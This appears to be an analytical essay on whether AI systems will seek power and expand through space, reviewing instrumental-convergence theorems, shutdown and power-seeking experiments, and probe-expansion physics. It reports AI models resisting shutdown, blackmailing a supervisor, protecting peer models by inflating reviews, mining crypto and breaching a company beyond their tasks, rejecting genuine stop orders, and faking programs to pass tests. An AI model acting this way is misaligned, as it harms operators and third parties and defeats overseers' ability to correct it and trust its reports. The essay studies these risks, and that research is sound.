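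One informal argument is that developers will build misaligned AI and that misaligned AI will seek to disempower people. Thorstad answers that misalignment comes in degrees. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. The argument requires an AI that gives far too little weight to human disempowerment, or one that values something else so highly that the gains outweigh any concern about disempowering people. He grants that training can produce goals nobody intended, but says that the known cases involve very simple systems or far milder misalignment. As evidence that language models have a better grasp of what people want, he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused on moral grounds.

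The refusal is good evidence against the old worry that an AI would take an instruction literally because it could not understand what its users meant. But it is weak evidence about what the same system would do if it had other goals and a real opportunity, because a system that knows which answer people want can give that answer regardless of its goals.

Thorstad then raises three challenges to the theorem, one of which he calls premise shifting. Turner and colleagues argue that agents will resist shutdown, which would help to explain why people could not stop an AI that was already trying to disempower them, but not why an AI would try in the first place. Their definition of power does not explain this either, because an agent has more POWER whenever it is better placed to achieve its goals, even if its goal is to save the whales.

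The challenge of threat durability is that a danger is not very serious if it is easy to fix. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. In each one, the AI does something like counting sheep. In the small case above, replacing Off with nine such states gives twelve permanent end states in all. If their rewards are independent, the best state is in Dreamland nine times in twelve. Adding harmless states to the model therefore makes an agent that avoided shutdown three times in four enter Dreamland three times in four.

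Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If the calculation is right, developers can remove the threat by teaching AI systems about Dreamland. If a clever AI would see that the nine states are much the same and value them alike, then counting states was never a good way to predict what it would do. The arithmetic supports this second point, because if all nine harmless states must share a single random reward, the group wins only one time in four, just as Off did.

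A defender of the theorem can still explain why an AI might avoid both Dreamland and shutdown. Many goals concern things that vary among the futures in which the AI stays active in the world, such as how many houses or paperclips exist, while few concern the difference between counting sheep and counting goats. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on an assumption about what the AI's goals concern, not on the number of states.

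The last challenge is that we learn little about an agent by shuffling its rewards. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Of the 24 ways to shuffle those values, 18 give a crime the highest value, the same odds as for the agent that avoided shutdown. Yet nobody would conclude that Thorstad is law-abiding by luck. Adding more crimes to the list would make the odds look worse without making him any more dangerous. His upbringing made some sets of values far more likely than others, and he expects training to do the same for an AI.

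### How much the objections leave standing

Turner and colleagues partly anticipated the last point. They note that counting shuffles gives each one equal weight, although people may be more likely to specify some reward functions than others. The count reflects the view of an observer who knows nothing about the agent's goals. How much we know about those goals depends on training. Developers can check how an AI behaves in millions of ordinary tasks, but they can't safely test what it would do with a real chance to take over the world. They could know its goals well in ordinary tasks and still know almost nothing about what goals it would pursue if it had that chance.

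Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar built on the same model to study trained agents in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). Thorstad reads their result as also concerning keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, rather than the pursuit of power itself. On this reading, the result still does not show that trained agents would disempower humans.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow reached a more sceptical conclusion in *Instrumental divergence*. According to Thorstad, he found that if we assume little about an AI's designers, we can expect it to favour only a few things, which do not include power: preserving its options, preserving its current goals, and leaving less of the future to chance. Gallow adds that disempowering humanity might close off options, because it would leave the AI with fewer agents to interact with.

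Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, reply that Gallow mostly studies single decisions, while dangerous AI behaviour would involve long sequences of them. They think what he says about sequences is compatible with instrumental convergence. The objection matters because power is mainly useful for later choices, so an agent that will only ever make one decision has no reason to acquire power first.

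They also answer the philosopher Nate Sharadin, who holds that extreme power is often no more useful for achieving a goal than moderate power, and that seeking it has drawbacks. They argue that these drawbacks would be small for an AI far more capable than people, and that more power would continue to help with an open-ended goal. They add that an AI might seek power even if it had a more direct way to reach its goal. Drinking water may matter most for staying alive, but people also look after their health in other ways. Similarly, an AI that can do many things at once could pursue its goal directly while also gathering power.

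Others doubt that advanced AI will maximise anything, and expect it to follow a mixture of learned habits that different situations trigger. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung respond that such a system could still plan, and so could work out that power is useful. This seems right, but their further claim that power-seeking is formally optimal for most reward functions relies on the theorem by Turner and colleagues, so it cannot answer Thorstad. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also think it plausible that many people would take control of humanity if they could do so securely, whereas Thorstad thinks most people find the prospect unappealing. Neither side offers evidence about what people would do.

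### Which kinds of power can be compared?

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) is the most careful defence of the basic idea. Tarsney wanted a result that did not depend on rewards or on a particular kind of environment. In his model, an agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events towards one of a finite number of outcomes. Its power at any point is the range of probabilities it could give to those outcomes. The agent maximises expected utility, and its goals are random in the sense that no outcome is favoured in advance, no set of goals is ruled out, and the agent is not indifferent between all outcomes.

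Tarsney then proves how such an agent chooses between two positions, X and Y, under four definitions of "more power".

| X gives more power than Y if | An agent with random goals chooses X |
|---|---|
| It can do everything from X that it can do from Y, and more | More than half the time |
| X extends what it can do from Y in every direction | Almost certainly |
| X offers everything Y does, and more, once we relabel the outcomes | At least half the time |
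| X extends what Y offers in every direction, once we relabel the outcomes | More than half the time |

Extra money, energy or computing power could expand what an agent can do in every direction, which gives some support to the claim about resources. Tarsney calls that link tenuous because it assumes that the resource helps with every possible end. Gallow had warned that it is easy to define power so that it is useful by definition. Tarsney replies that simple results can still be informative. For example, any agent whose options would expand in every direction with more power would accept some small risk of a bad outcome to get it.

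The larger difficulty is that most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and the four definitions may all fail to apply to such choices. Tarsney proves that a better definition would not solve this, because no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with random goals will prefer. His proof works for any number of outcomes, but an example with four shows why. Position X lets the agent rule out one outcome, leaving the other three with a chance of 1/3 each. Position Y lets it raise one outcome to a chance of 1/2, leaving the others with 1/6 each.

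An agent that would be happy with any outcome except one prefers X, where it is sure to avoid the bad outcome, to Y, where it has a 1/6 chance of getting it. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers Y, where its chance of getting that outcome is 1/2, compared with 1/3 in X. X therefore gives more useful power to an agent that is easy to please, and Y to one that is hard to please. Without knowing which kind of agent is more common, we cannot say which position most agents would choose.

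This problem shrinks as power becomes nearly complete. An agent that can bring about almost any outcome with near certainty can do almost as well as possible whatever its goals are, so most agents would be tempted to seek such power. Tarsney makes an exception for agents whose prospects are already very good without it, such as the AI in the previous section that already has a 99.9 percent chance of getting its million items. He makes another for cases where the attempt would sacrifice too much. If future AI systems have many rivals of similar strength and no realistic hope of complete control, he thinks the theorems may be of relatively little help in predicting what they will do.

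Seeking power also does not always mean taking it from someone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could choose the toppings by speaking up. Each has complete power over the order, and nobody has lost any. Agents compete for power when they want different things and will not give way, which is what people who fear a takeover expect. Tarsney leaves it to future work to determine when disempowering others is itself a convergent goal.

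Tarsney is unsure how much weight the whole argument for catastrophe deserves, and he does not claim that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random. But he points out that even a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligence would seek power would be "more than enough to worry about". That is a fair answer to anyone who demands proof before taking precautions, but evidence about training is still needed to show whether the probability is that high.

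### From open options to other galaxies

Of these models, only the one by Benson-Tilsen and Soares deals directly with space travel. In it, the agent has no useful actions in a distant region until it has spent the resources needed to get there. If the region then yields more resources than the journey used, and the agent can use the surplus to improve some other region, every optimal plan takes resources from the distant region. This is close to a mathematical version of Bostrom's argument about probes that need few resources, and it assumes that they need few. Other assumptions also favour expansion. The agent scores only the final state, so delay does not count against a plan, and it can predict the results of its actions even where other agents live.

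The theorem by Turner and colleagues is about abstract states, so applying it to space means deciding what those states represent. An AI that has built probes can still choose whether to launch them, but once it has launched them, it may be unable to call them back. A preference for open options is therefore a better reason to acquire the ability to expand than to use it. However, waiting also removes options, because the expansion of the universe carries more galaxies out of reach as time passes.

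Counting options also doesn't show how strongly an AI would prefer to go into space. Suppose an AI can reach a million permanent states without leaving Earth and another 999 million only by going into space, and the rewards of these states are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The state with the highest reward will be in space 99.9 percent of the time. But the best of n such rewards averages n/(n + 1), so the best state on Earth is already worth 0.999999 on average, and going into space adds less than a millionth. If the journey carried a one in a thousand risk of destruction, and destruction were worth 0, almost all such AIs would stay on Earth.

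An AI with an open-ended goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, would accept that risk, but none of these theorems shows that training will produce such a goal.

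## Do today's AI systems seek resources they were not given?

Since 2025, researchers have tested many real AI systems to see whether training gives them open-ended goals. Most tests involve language models or AI agents. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools such as a command line, so that it can act over many steps instead of only answering questions.

An AI agent may take resources without permission for different reasons. Suppose an agent has to analyse some data and rents extra computers without asking. If the analysis needs those computers, the agent has exceeded its authority for the sake of its task. If it rents more than the analysis could use, or keeps them after delivering the results, it is acquiring resources beyond the task. An agent with an open-ended drive to acquire resources would keep doing this across unrelated tasks, without stopping at any amount. Most of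 what researchers have seen so far fits an agent trying to complete its task. At least one case seems to go beyond that, and none shows an open-ended drive.

Researchers have also studied resource acquisition less than one might expect. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could lead to a loss of control. It rated the evidence for six of them, including self-preservation and strategic deception, "weakly plausible". This grade describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the danger. Resource acquisition is not one of the eight properties, and neither of the review's two studies of self-preservation tested for it.

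### Answers on paper

The easiest test is to ask a model what it would do. InstrumentalEval is a set of 76 hand-written scenarios in which a model might propose evading shutdown, gaining unauthorised access or copying itself. In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, Hoscilowicz (2026) ran it on Qwen3, a family of models that anyone can download, and added one of two short endings to every prompt. One was an instruction to put uninterrupted completion of the model's objective first and to keep control of the resources it needed. The other was an instruction not to deceive, replicate or resist shutdown.

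A second AI model acting as judge found instrumental strategies in 81.69 percent of the larger instruction-following version's answers with the first ending and 2.82 percent with the other. The raw version of the same model, not trained to follow instructions, still gave such answers about a quarter of the time when the prompt forbade them. This suggests that models learn these strategies from human text, and that later training lets whoever writes the prompt switch them on or off.

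Every condition in the experiment included an added ending, so the results don't show what the models would propose if nobody steered them either way. The models also only had to write about taking control of something, which they could do without giving anything up or taking any risk.

### Refusing to stop

Shutdown experiments go further because they let the model act. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems, which each model fetched one at a time by running a command. Partway through, the model learned that running the command again would start a script that shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. Thorstad (2026) reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 percent of the time.

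An instruction to comply with shutdown cut resistance to shutdown to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. When Grok 4 was told to comply even if that interfered with its task, the figure was still 67 percent. It fell to 2 percent when the model was told that the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction". A team at Google DeepMind then told three leading models exactly how to shut themselves down, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the team told the models that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system.

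That last result is the most informative, because a model that valued its own survival should have resisted harder when told it would be wiped. The models seem to have resisted because they had a task to finish and unclear instructions about what took priority. Thorstad adds that nobody would have been harmed in the experiment, that it was one study of one task, and that most of the resistance came from one model. The last point is the least reassuring, because a company can run many copies of one model.

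People who expect instrumental convergence can accept all of this, since their argument does not rely on a survival instinct. They can add that an instruction works only against behaviour that someone has foreseen. A developer who has seen models resist shutdown can tell them not to, but may not think to forbid every other useful thing an agent could take. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of a survival drive and fairly good evidence that capable models find instrumental strategies for themselves. It also shows that most of these models still followed a clear order over the strategy.

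A better-known experiment placed models in a fictional company. Anthropic's Claude 4 could infer from emails that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. The study covered 16 models. Uuk and colleagues point out that the study's design made harmful action the only way for a model to keep pursuing its goal, and that some models reasoned about what was good for the organisation, not about themselves. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) notes that Anthropic had not observed such blackmail in practice, and argues that apparent self-preservation can be a side effect of ordinary goal pursuit. The experiments don't demonstrate an animal-like survival drive, but they don't rule one out. Omohundro and Bostrom's argument doesn't require such a drive, because they predicted that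 self-preservation would arise from ordinary goal pursuit.

*Survive at All Costs* (2026) compared different kinds of pressure. Qwen3-8B, a small model, made risky choices in 8.2 percent of cases. The figure rose to 14.6 percent when the prompt stressed the model's own value, to 17.5 percent when it stressed long-term interests, and to 46.4 percent when it stressed completing the task. This again suggests that the task matters more than survival, but the comparison doesn't fully separate the two, because the task prompt also included a warning that the model would "become nothing" once it was shut down.

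One result doesn't fit this pattern. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz put seven models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, into scenarios at a fictional AI company. All seven acted at significant rates to protect other models from shutdown, for example by inflating a performance review or saving a copy of the other model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Protecting another model doesn't obviously help a model with its own task. One explanation in Fortune's later coverage is that the models imitate a human reluctance to let others come to harm. If so, imitation may also explain some of the self-preservation in other tests, which would make those tests a poor guide to how a system that really pursued a goal would behave.

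### Ordinary work on a computer

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) measured how often agents overreach in everyday work, which a test built around a crisis can't show. It had seven models run an isolated Linux computer. Each run had ten tasks of up to 25 steps, and the models attempted 2,800 tasks in all. Every task had an acceptable solution, but overreaching could look useful. For instance, a model that had to create an account with permission only to read log files might also give itself full control of the machine.

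An AI judge flagged 51 of the 2,800 tasks, or 1.82 percent, as power-seeking, and human reviewers agreed in 40 cases. After correction for the judge's errors, the rate ranged from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.56 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini's figure probably overstates its power-seeking, because it often went on to later tasks in the queue without waiting for instructions, which Azarm and colleagues attribute largely to hallucination.

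They scored resource acquisition separately, counting behaviour such as hoarding resources and collecting data the task did not need. The average was 0.87 percent before correction, and the highest score was 3.7 percent, for GPT-5 mini. Yet the same model scored only 0.8 percent for power-seeking overall. Resource acquisition is part of power-seeking, so the two scores must rest on different judgements of the same logs. Scores this low depend a good deal on what the judge counts as necessary for the task.

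Two further results suggest that models overreached to complete their tasks. They overreached in 8.7 percent of tasks that took them 16 to 20 steps, compared with 1.0 percent of those that took five or fewer. A threat to terminate models with a low pass rate did not increase power-seeking. The rate was 1 percent with the threat alone and 2 percent without it, or about 7 and 14 tasks out of 700. Under the threat, Claude Opus 4.6 showed self-preservation of a sort by often going back to repair assigned tasks it had failed, and it openly gave its reason.

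Some models were less compliant when a security alert told them to stop. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70 percent of the alerts, and GPT-5.2 about 40 percent, even though the alerts carried the correct code. Claude's stated reason was that someone must have stolen the code, while GPT-5.2 asked for a signed message, which the system could not provide. Azarm and colleagues did not count this as power-seeking. It is sensible for an administrator to be suspicious of unexpected orders, but rejecting a real and urgent order to stop would be a serious problem.

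*SysAdmin* gives good reason to think the models it tested rarely grab resources during short technical jobs. It is less informative about rare or subtle cases. The reviewers checked only a sample of the tasks that the judge had passed as harmless, and the judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was also one of the models tested. To check the judge, Azarm and colleagues told a model to seek power. The judge caught it every time, but an agent acting on its own might be less blatant. Ten short tasks also give a model little time to benefit from any resources it gathers.

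### Incidents nobody planned

The clearest case of an AI system acquiring resources beyond its task was found by accident. A team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba was training ROME, an agent for software work, when a firewall flagged attempts to reach the internal network and traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining. The team suspected a faulty setting or an outside attacker until it compared the times of the alerts with its training records. According to the team's paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), the agent itself had diverted graphics processors from training to mining and opened a connection to an outside machine. It had not been prompted to do any of this, and its tasks did not require it.

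Money is a very general resource. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) observed that digital currency would let AI agents set up businesses, draft contracts and exchange funds. *Let It Flow* describes the agent's behaviour only as an instrumental side effect of training and gives no reasoning behind it, though some retellings say the agent had a plan of this kind. The agent may have had a use for money, or it may have reproduced a pattern from its training data, since people who break into cloud servers often use them for mining. The alerts recurred over several training runs, which makes a single freak error unlikely, but *Let It Flow* gives no rate. Before calling this an open-ended drive, one would want to know whether the agent tried to keep the proceeds and whether it kept mining when it had other work to do.

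A much larger incident followed in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity test. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, judged in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test scored them.

In METR's interpretation, the agents took access and information that nobody had given them in order to do well on the test. That goal can be quite limited, because an agent has no further use for the access once it knows how the scoring works. It becomes open-ended if the agent wants the highest possible score and the score has no upper limit. Either way, hundreds of agents attacked a real company without any apparent wish to accumulate power. An AI takeover might not require an open-ended goal either, though expansion into space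 probably would.

Also in August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8 percent of runs. This figure isn't comparable to the much lower rate of power-seeking in *SysAdmin*, because an unsanctioned action can be anything the agent had no permission to do. The count doesn't show how many of the 19 were attempts to get resources.

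The Institute has also tested skills that an AI would need to copy itself onto other computers, the nearest thing today to a self-replicating probe. Success rates in controlled settings rose from under 5 percent to over 60 percent in two years. Uuk and colleagues, who looked only at models released up to mid-2025, called the evidence on autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies they assessed pointed in opposite directions. Neither study showed an AI repeatedly copying itself without human help while finding resources and avoiding detection. The rising success rates show that models are acquiring the necessary skills, but not that any model would use them unasked or keep making copies once it had enough.

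### Knowing better and doing better

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued in 2023 that language models are less dangerous in this respect than older theories suggest. As Thorstad presents their case, people worried about badly specified goals because they imagined writing a goal as a formula, which a machine would follow literally. People can give a language model its goal in ordinary words, and the model understands well what people care about, so it is much less likely to exploit a careless phrase.

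The same point applies to goals that training instils by accident. In one experiment, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys also came to value the keys, and where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. This is a simple version of what the expansion argument predicts, because the agent kept gathering a resource that no longer served its purpose. Thorstad replies that any current language model can explain why hoarding keys would be a mistake, and that a system trained on text from nearly every area of human knowledge is unlikely to make that mistake.

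However, a model can understand a value without acting on it. In *SysAdmin*, GPT-5 mini failed to build some database software, so it read the test file and made a fake program that gave the expected answers. It wrote in its notes that it would "craft a wrapper that satisfies its checks". It could hardly have written the fake without knowing what the test was for. In other experiments, language models that were losing to a chess program manipulated the game or disabled their opponent. This resembles the behavior of Omohundro's chess robot on a small scale.

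Uuk and colleagues describe another study in which researchers trained models in a series of environments that were increasingly easy to cheat. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward functions without being taught to. They did so less than 1 percent of the time, but training them to be harmless did not eliminate the behaviour.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument is therefore strongest for systems that get their goals from written instructions, and it weakens as companies rely more on rewards for completing tasks. Such rewards can change how a model acts without changing its moral understanding. ROME was being trained this way when it began to mine cryptocurrency. Still, cheating on a test is far less extreme than sacrificing humanity for resources. Moral understanding makes the crudest errors less likely, but it does not guarantee that an agent will stop acquiring resources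 when it has enough.

### What would count as evidence of an open-ended drive

A more direct experiment would measure how many resources an agent tries to acquire. Researchers could give it a calculation that needs ten processors and let it acquire more at a small cost. If it sought processors only for the task, it would stop at ten, or slightly above for safety. If it took a thousand and kept them after delivering the result, it would be acquiring more than the task required. They could then vary the task, the instructions and the type of resource, and raise the cost. An agent whose demand never levelled off, and which accepted ever greater risks to get more, would have the kind of preference that makes a gamble on world control attractive.

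Researchers could also test how far ahead an agent looks by offering it a choice between a little computing power now and much more after its task has ended. An agent that would give up nothing now for more computing power next year has no reason to launch a probe that takes twenty years to produce a return. Researchers could also measure how much of its resources an agent devotes to defence against possible rivals.

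As in existing experiments, an agent might realise that the processors were part of a test. Uuk and colleagues think researchers may never be able to run fully realistic tests for the most dangerous properties responsibly. But even in an artificial setting, developers could learn something by testing the same model before and after it trains on longer tasks. Azarm and colleagues want future tests to last days or weeks, so that an agent has time to benefit from what it gathers. If a model's demand for unneeded resources grew as its training tasks became longer, that would be direct evidence that training pushes AI systems towards open-ended goals. If demand stayed flat while the model became more capable, link 2 would look weaker, at least for systems that companies train in this way.

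## How far and how fast could machines spread through space?

Link 3 of the chain depends on physics and engineering. Whatever an AI wants, its machines can spread only if they can travel between stars and arrive in working order. Known physics seems to allow this, even between galaxies, and a star gives off far more energy than the launches would need. The harder part is building what must exist before the first launch, which is an industry big enough to send the probes and a machine that can make everything it needs out of raw rock. Nobody has built either.

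### Six hours of sunlight

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) gives the most detailed plan for spreading through space. It uses humanity as an example to show how easily aliens could have reached us, but the plan would work the same way for an AI. The plan assumes that people will eventually be able to do anything nature does, including making things that copy themselves, and that any task that can be performed can be automated.

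The first step is to take Mercury apart and turn it into a Dyson swarm, a very large number of collectors that orbit a star and capture much of its light. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere as wide as its orbit, comes to 3.92 kg per square metre. This is equivalent to a layer of iron half a millimetre thick, which is plenty for thin mirrors.

Work begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface. A third of the sunlight becomes useful power, and a tenth of that power lifts material into space, at about 9 million joules per kilogram. Turning the material into collectors takes five years. On these figures, the first square kilometre lifts enough material in five years to make about 670 more, and each of those does the same. Six such rounds would produce more than the 4 × 10¹⁶ square kilometres needed. In Armstrong and Sandberg's simulation, the job took 31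 years, and most of the planet disappeared in the last four. If each round took fifty years instead of five, the job would take roughly three centuries.

The swarm then powers the launches. A fixed launcher, such as a gun that pushes with magnetic coils, fires each probe straight at its target galaxy, and the probe coasts for millions or billions of years. It needs fuel only to slow down at the far end. The part that has to arrive is the replicator, which builds copies of itself and other machines. Armstrong and Sandberg gave it a mass of 30 grams, including its AI and its arms. The rest of the probe is a rocket for braking:

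launch mass = 0.03 kg × e^(artanh(v)/u)

Here v is the cruising speed and u is the rocket's effective exhaust speed, both as fractions of the speed of light, and artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent. For a fission rocket, u is 0.0397. At half the speed of light, artanh(v) is 0.549, so a probe carrying a 30-gram replicator would have a mass of about 31 tonnes. At 80 percent of the speed of light, a probe with the same engine would have a mass of 32 million tonnes, so faster probes require better engines.

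| Braking method | Cruising speed (share of light speed) | Launch mass | Galaxies in reach | Probes per galaxy | Time for the swarm to collect the energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes |
| Fusion rocket | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours |
| Antimatter rocket | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours |
| No rocket | 99% | 1 kg | 4.1 billion | 40 | 24 minutes |

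A probe without a rocket can still slow down, because the expansion of space gradually reduces its speed relative to the galaxies it passes. This works only for the most distant targets.

The six hours in the paper's title are the time needed to collect the energy, not a realistic launch schedule. Sending all 1.5 billion fusion probes in six hours would require 70,000 launches per second. Spreading the launches over a thousand years would require one about every 20 seconds, and the delay would make almost no difference.

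When a replicator reaches a new galaxy, it lands on an asteroid or planet, gathers sunlight and builds larger machines. These build another Dyson swarm, which launches a second wave of probes at the galaxy's stars. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that two or three generations of replicators would be enough to reach nearly every star.

### The assumptions that carry the result

Armstrong and Sandberg consider rocket efficiency and dust the weakest parts of their design. They assume that the fission rocket can use 90 percent of the energy that fission releases, though they estimate that current reactor designs would use only a little over half. At 50 percent, the launch mass rises from 31 tonnes to about 3,400 tonnes. The swarm could still collect the energy for the whole fleet in about two days. Fuel would be a bigger problem, because the fleet would need more than thirty times as much uranium-235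 as Mercury would contain at the abundance they assume. The builders would have to make fuel from the more common uranium-238 or mine other planets as well.

The result is even more sensitive to dust. At 99 percent of the speed of light, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a hand grenade, which is as much as the probe can survive. The number of probes to send so that one can be expected to arrive is

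R = e^(dAρ)

where d is the distance, A the probe's cross-section and ρ the density of dangerous grains. For the farthest galaxies R is 30.7, which Armstrong and Sandberg round up to 40. With ten times as much dust, it would be 30.7¹⁰, or about 700 trillion probes per galaxy. They accept that it would then be hard to get beyond the Local Group, which consists of the Milky Way, Andromeda and about fifty smaller galaxies.

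Armstrong and Sandberg also assume that a probe can fold down to a cross-section of one square centimetre while it coasts. A 1 kg probe could fold into a rod a metre or more long. A 35-tonne probe made mostly of uranium would have to be about 18 km long, so the heavier probes would probably need shields. They mention shielding, such as a light screen that flies ahead of the probe, but leave it out of their calculations.

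The 30-gram replicator is the largest assumption. It rests on comparisons with nature, such as an acorn, which weighs about a gram and grows into a tree that uses sunlight to make more acorns. But an acorn has soil, air and water to grow in. The heaviest design in the plan, which Robert Freitas worked out in 1980, weighs 500 tonnes and takes 500 years to copy itself. With that payload, the launches would use between 754 and 11,400 years of the swarm's energy output, depending on the rocket, which is still short compared with the journey. The plan thus makes a strong case that energy would not stop an expanding AI, but a much weaker one that anyone could build the replicator.

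### From nearby stars to the last reachable galaxy

How fast self-replicating probes could spread through a galaxy usually depends more on their flight speed than on how long they take to copy themselves. *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* (2012) describes probes that fly at 1 percent of the speed of light, travel 100 light years at a time and take 1,000 years to make copies. Each flight lasts 10,000 years, so the probes advance 100 light years every 11,000 years. At that pace they would cross the Milky Way, which is about 100,000 light years wide, in roughly 11 million years. If copying took ten times as long, the crossing would take 20 million years.

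Filling the galaxy takes little longer than crossing it. *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (2019) notes that one settled system needs only 36 doublings to become 100 billion. The galaxy is old enough for this to have happened already, unless each settlement waited more than 270 million years between launches. Even very slow craft could fill the galaxy. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) considers ships limited to a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, about as fast as our own interplanetary probes. Stars move relative to one another, so they would carry settlements to new neighbours, and a ship could use the gravity of a fast-moving star to gain speed. But such a ship would take about 40,000 years to reach even the nearest star, and would still have to work when it arrived.

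Olson, in *Capturing the cosmos*, assumes much faster probes. In his timetable, intelligent life reaches every star we can see at night within 1,000 years of the launch, fills the Milky Way in less than a million years and fills the Local Group in 20 million. The first figure is slightly too short, because a few bright stars, such as Deneb, are more than 1,000 light years away. Travelling at about a quarter of the speed of light would be enough for the other two.

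The expansion of the universe limits how far machines could spread. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that something leaving today at the speed of light could eventually reach places that are now up to 16.5 billion light years away. Ord estimates that this reachable universe contains about 20 billion galaxies, fewer than 5 percent of those we can see. A craft that travels at a fraction F of the speed of light can reach F times as far, and therefore F³ of the volume. At 10 percent of the speed of light, it could reach a thousandth of the volume, or about 20 million galaxies. A craft slower than about 0.2 percent of the speed of light may never leave the Milky Way.

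Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that probes starting at 99 percent of the speed of light could reach only 4.1 billion galaxies. Their probes coast and gradually lose speed, which limits them to about 13.3 billion light years and reduces the reachable volume by nearly half. Armstrong and Sandberg also counted only bright galaxies. These two differences explain almost all of the gap between their figure and Ord's.

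An expanding AI would have little reason to hurry. According to Ord, about three galaxies become unreachable every year, but that is only one part in five billion of the total, and a delay of 50 million years would put about 1 percent out of reach. An AI that could make its probes even slightly faster or more reliable by waiting would gain more than it lost. Rivals would give it some reason to hurry, but a faster probe can make up for a later launch. Olson notes that a probe at 51 percent of the speed of light reaches the nearest large galaxy 100,000 years before one at 50 percent, so a competitor could launch centuries later and still arrive first. A group that wanted the galaxies for itself would therefore have reason to improve its probes before launching and to stop anyone else from launching later.

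Seven out of eight of these galaxies could never send anything back to Earth. A probe that travels more than half of the 16.5 billion light years can't return, and neither can its signals, and a sphere with half the radius holds only an eighth of the volume. An AI would have a reason to take the galaxies beyond that distance only if it cared about what happened there or wanted to keep them from others. A paperclip maximiser would care, because paperclips anywhere would serve its goal equally well. An AI that wanted extra matter to defend its home planet or do calculations there would have no use for most of the reachable universe.

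All these distances depend on the standard cosmological model, in which the expansion of space keeps accelerating. Ord warns that this is not settled. If the acceleration ended, the limit might not apply and machines could go further.

Olson doubts that an AI would start such an expansion on its own. He expects a small, secretive group of people, closer to a religious cult than to a space agency, to launch the probes. He thinks instructions that confine an AI to a small region of space and time should be fairly easy to write, compared with instructions to make everyone happy. A limit on distance is easier to state than human happiness, but his argument assumes that the AI will want to follow its instructions, and a misaligned AI, by definition, may not want to.

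### Forty-four doublings

An AI that took over the Earth would start with far less power than a Dyson swarm provides. People use about 2 × 10¹³ watts, while the Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶. Getting from one to the other takes

log₂(3.8 × 10²⁶ / 2 × 10¹³) ≈ 44 doublings

or 45 from Ord's lower estimate of human power use. That means 44 years at one doubling a year, and 440 years at one a decade. After the first 13 doublings, industry would use as much power as all the sunlight that reaches Earth, so most later growth would have to take place in space.

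Growth can't continue at this pace beyond the Sun. Another 37 doublings would require all the starlight in the Milky Way, but no machine could cross the galaxy in 37 years. Once an industry uses all of its star's energy output, the volume of space it can draw on grows at most with the cube of time.

The doubling time depends on how long an industry needs to make another copy of everything it uses. Today, the supply of workers limits growth, because a new factory is of little use without people to run it. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026), a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, considers what would happen if AI could do all the thinking that people do and robots could do the physical work. He started with the US government's tables of what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017 and replaced workers with robots and computer chips. He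 then calculated the fastest the whole system could grow by reinvesting its output, using a method that goes back to von Neumann.

He found that output could double about once a year, or in well under two years allowing for construction time. If half the output were consumed, it would double every 20 months. An economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3*, a more detailed study in the same series, also allows for cheaper, shorter-lived buildings and other changes in production methods, and estimates a doubling time of four to eight months.

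Energy supply is the tightest constraint. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* calculates a payback time for each sector, the time its equipment must run to produce enough to replace itself, counting indirect inputs. The economy can't grow faster than its slowest essential sector allows. If power stations take a year to replace what went into them, robots that can build other robots in a month won't speed growth much.

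*The Industrial Explosion*, published by Forethought, reaches a similar figure in a different way. In its first stage, AI directs human workers and raises physical output about tenfold within a few years. Robots then take over the physical work, and with current physical technology their numbers could double about once a year. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years, according to the paper. In the last stage, very small machines build almost anything that physics permits.

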